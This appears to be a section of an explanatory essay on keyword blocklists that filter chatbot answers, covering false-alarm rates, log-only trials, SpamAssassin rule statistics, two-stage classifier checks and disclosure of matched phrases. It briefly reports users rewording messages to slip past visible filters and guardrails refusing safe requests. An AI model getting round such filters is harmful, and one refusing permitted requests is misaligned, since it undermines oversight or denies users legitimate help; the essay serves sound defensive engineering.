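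The system uses the keyword list only on pupils' questions. A separate classifier checks the model's answers in blocks of 512 tokens and stops the answer if it flags one. Fei and colleagues don't explain this choice, but answers are usually much longer than questions, so each entry has more chances to match. A list that works on requests may therefore need new tests, and probably fewer entries, before a company uses it on outputs. The researchers published no false alarm rate for the list alone, so nobody outside the project can tell how much the scoring helped.

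### Strings that ordinary text almost never contains

The list of invented brand names in *One Polluted Page Is Enough* raised no false alarms in 275 answers based on unpolluted web pages. The paper also checked all 80 names against the vocabulary of a Chinese word-splitting program and a list of real brands, which is an easy way to spot weak entries in advance, and found that seven already had a meaning.

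They then searched 1,680 answers that models had written without web pages, where a fake brand could appear only by coincidence. They found five matches, a false alarm rate of 0.3%, and all five came from two of those seven names. Four came from a pair of characters that can mean "and cloud", which appeared in phrases like "image quality and cloud service". The fifth was the title of a video game and a nickname for a range of backpacks. Dropping the seven names would have prevented every false alarm in the test.

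Whole-word matching would probably have prevented the four "and cloud" errors too, but Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program must first find where each word ends. In English, the program only has to check that every match, including a phrase, starts and ends at a word boundary. That would stop the entry "make a bomb" from matching "make a bombe".

The same researchers had much less success with a list of 36 common warning phrases, such as "avoid" and "not recommended". They used it to check whether any of 1,154 answers that named a fake brand warned against that brand. The list flagged ten answers. They read the eight clearest cases, and all eight recommended the brand. One praised an oven because it "avoids cooking failure". Almost none of the answers were real warnings, so even a better list would have had low precision on this set.

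Some of a company's own strings are nearly as distinctive as an invented name. One example from LiteLLM is a pattern for Amazon access keys, which consist of "AKIA" followed by 16 capital letters or digits. Internal project names can also work if the company chooses the entry carefully. "project_titan" will hardly ever appear in an innocent answer, but "Titan" would block answers about Saturn's largest moon.

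### Trying an entry before it blocks anything

A developer can run a new entry on real traffic without blocking anything, and then read what it matched. LiteLLM's logging mode still scans the answer after the request has matched, so one trial covers both requests and answers. AWS's *GuardrailWord* describes a setting for each listed word, which lets a company try one new entry while the rest of the list keeps blocking. Wikimedia Commons' *Abuse filter*, a page about filters on edits to the media library, describes a plan to run most new filters in a log-only mode for a few days first.

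Real traffic contains bad text at its actual rate, so the precision in the trial is close to what users will experience. But somebody still has to judge the flags, and a few days may be too short to test a rare phrase. If an entry matches one answer in 10,000, the developer needs about 300,000 answers to collect 30 flags. Even if all 30 are right, the entry's true precision could plausibly be as low as 90%. The log also doesn't record the bad answers that the entry missed.

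People who can't run such trials often don't know what their lists catch. Jhaver et al. (2022), in *Designing Word Filter Tools for Creator-led Comment Moderation*, interviewed 19 content creators who used word filters on their audience's comments. The creators struggled to write good filters because they couldn't easily tell what the filters caught. The researchers built FilterBuddy, a tool for YouTube creators that previews what a filter would catch, according to Rutgers' *FilterBuddy tool is designed to protect minority content creators from online hate*. A company that stores its model's answers could test new blocklist entries against them in the same way, which would be much faster than waiting for new traffic.

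### Counting false alarms for every entry

Suppose a company tries four entries on 100,000 answers and has someone read every flag.

| Entry | Flags | Right | Wrong | Sensible decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "forge a prescription" | 12 | 11 | 1 | Block |
| "lethal dose" | 40 | 6 | 34 | Check the context before blocking |
| "shoot" | 900 | 1 | 899 | Remove |
| "burner phone" | 0 | 0 | 0 | Keep testing |

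Removing "shoot" raises the list's precision from 2% to 33%, because that entry causes 899 of the 934 false alarms. The list then misses only one more bad answer. Some other entries can stay without a second check if an exception pattern like DICTION's excludes the one harmless context that causes most of their false alarms.

Spam filters have long used counts like these. *Hit Frequencies*, from the documentation of the free spam filter Apache SpamAssassin, describes a program that runs every rule on mail already sorted into spam and good messages, then reports what percentage of each group the rule matches. Many of the rules check things other than phrases, such as the server that sent the message, but the counting is the same. In the example report, one rule matched about 90 of 2,614 spam messages and 6 of 3,703 good ones. The developers ran these tests every night and after each change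 to the rules.

According to an old version of Apache SpamAssassin's *Rules Project*, a new spam rule had to match more than 0.25% of spam and less than 1% of good mail, with a ratio of at least 0.95. The ratio is the percentage of spam matched divided by the sum of the percentages of spam and good mail matched, which equals the rule's precision when half of all mail is spam.

That standard would be far too lenient for a list that blocks chatbot answers. A rule with a ratio of 0.95 is 19 times as likely to match a spam message as a good one. If only one answer in 1,000 is bad, about 2% of the flags from a blocklist entry with the same ratio are correct. SpamAssassin also adds up points from all the rules that match, so one wrong match seldom causes a message to be marked as spam, whereas a blocklist blocks an answer after a single match.

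A longer list also needs a stricter limit on false matches for each entry. If each of 350 entries wrongly matches one acceptable answer in 10,000, and the matches are independent, the whole list blocks about 3.4% of acceptable answers.

Averages can hide an entry that fails badly for one group of people. *Bug 6155*, a report from Apache SpamAssassin's developers, notes that one rule had a 90% false positive rate on Japanese mail and two others had rates of 52% and 44%. All three still counted heavily towards marking a message as spam, because the test collection contained too little Japanese mail to affect the results. A company whose model answers in many languages should count false alarms separately for each, or it may not notice the false alarms from an entry like "negro", which is the ordinary Spanish word for "black".

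### Removing stale entries

Entries need to be recounted from time to time because usage changes. Apache SpamAssassin's *The Rule-QA application* describes a display that breaks down each rule's matches by message age in weeks, so developers can see whether the rule is matching more or less often. According to a page on Apache SpamAssassin's wiki, one group that wrote extra rules archived those that no longer caught spam, but kept testing them and could restore them if the spam returned. Archiving a rule is better than deleting it because no one has to write it again if it is needed later.

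The entries to look for are those that still match acceptable text after most of the bad uses have gone, as could happen with "delve" or "Elara". An entry that no longer matches anything does little harm. A falling number of matches is a useful hint, but only rechecking the flagged text shows whether the remaining flags are correct.

### Checking a match before acting on it

If a phrase is useful but ambiguous, a learned classifier can check each match before the filter blocks anything, as in the two-stage filter of *Deep Ignorance*. In the earlier example, a broad filter makes 90 correct flags and 4,995 false alarms in 100,000 sentences. If a classifier confirmed 90% of the correct flags and cleared 95% of the false alarms, 81 correct flags and about 250 false alarms would remain, raising precision from 1.8% to 24%.

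The improvement depends on requiring the list and the classifier to agree before a sentence is blocked. If either can block a sentence on its own, they catch 99 of the 100 bad sentences but raise about 9,700 false alarms. *PLLuM* (2025), a report on a family of Polish language models, describes a safety system with three classifiers and a keyword engine that blocks slurs and other banned expressions. The classifiers don't appear to recheck the keyword engine's matches, so its entries need to be very precise. When a classifier flags something, the system can ask the model to revise its answer instead of blocking it.

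These calculations assume that the list and the classifier make unrelated mistakes. The classifier will probably clear fewer false alarms than calculated, because offensive words also make classifiers more likely to flag text.

Classifiers also add false alarms when they screen text on their own. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested a filter called Jev on requests to a language model. The filter reduced the number of harmful requests answered from 527 of 720 to 17, but it raised refusals of safe requests from 3 of 250 to 27. The safe requests came from XSTest, which deliberately words them to resemble unsafe ones, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower. One of the three refusals recorded without the filter was actually a normal answer about pineapples joining political parties, which the researchers' keyword check had wrongly flagged as a refusal.

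### Should the user see the matched phrase?

Naming the matched phrase, as PromptGate does, helps users spot a false alarm, reword the request or report the mistake, but also reveals part of the list. LiteLLM's error message can include the keyword's category and severity as well. AWS's *GuardrailCustomWord* describes a result that gives the developer's software the matched word, so the developer can decide whether to show it to the user.

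Some users will use what they learn to get around the filter. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) found that users of the children's gaming platform often reworded and resent messages after the filter visibly masked their words. The researchers chose users whose messages the filter had already masked, so this doesn't show how most people would react.

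Keeping a filter secret makes its mistakes harder to correct, even for the people who review them. In 2021, an editor complained on Wikipedia's edit filter noticeboard (*Edit filter noticeboard/Archive 9*) that the number of private filters was getting in the way of clearing false positives. Wikimedia Commons planned a compromise in which even a hidden filter's error message would include a brief description of the filter's purpose.

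I think the choice should depend on the entry. A company loses little by telling people that its chatbot won't print a certain swear word, since most users could guess that. For a list of weapons-related terms, the company could name only the general subject and offer a way to report a mistake. Either message would have helped the user with the legal transcripts, because the code BLOCKLIST didn't show what to change.

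### Why keep a list at all?

People still keep blocklists partly because they are faster and cheaper than learned classifiers, which can use context but have to run a model on every text. LiteLLM's keyword filter runs on the company's own machines and calls no outside service.

A list is also predictable, because the same text gets the same result until someone changes the list. A developer can trace any block to one entry and fix it in minutes, while retraining a classifier takes longer and may change its decisions on unrelated text. One person can read 350 entries in an afternoon and question the odd ones, but nobody can check a classifier by reading its millions of numerical settings. *AppealMod* (2023) cites research in which volunteer forum moderators resisted replacing rule-based tools with machine learning, partly because they wanted to keep control of decisions.

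These advantages depend on somebody maintaining the list. In *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025), an interview study about hateful comments on disabled people, one creator described constantly adding new variations to her word filters. Another found that a ready-made filter on Twitch removed words he didn't consider offensive. A third filtered the keywords of a comment that a pornographic account kept posting, but the account still got through. Few participants had used word filters, so these are individual experiences, but they include both false alarms and misses.

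Better maintenance can't fix every miss, because some harmful text contains no suspicious phrase. A sentence that reveals a stranger's home address, for example, can consist entirely of ordinary words. Stranisci and colleagues ran guardrail models on the sentences that had passed all four of their training-data filters, and about 69% of the flags from one model, Llama Guard, were for privacy or intellectual property. Many of those flags may have been false alarms, but none of the filters was designed to detect either category.
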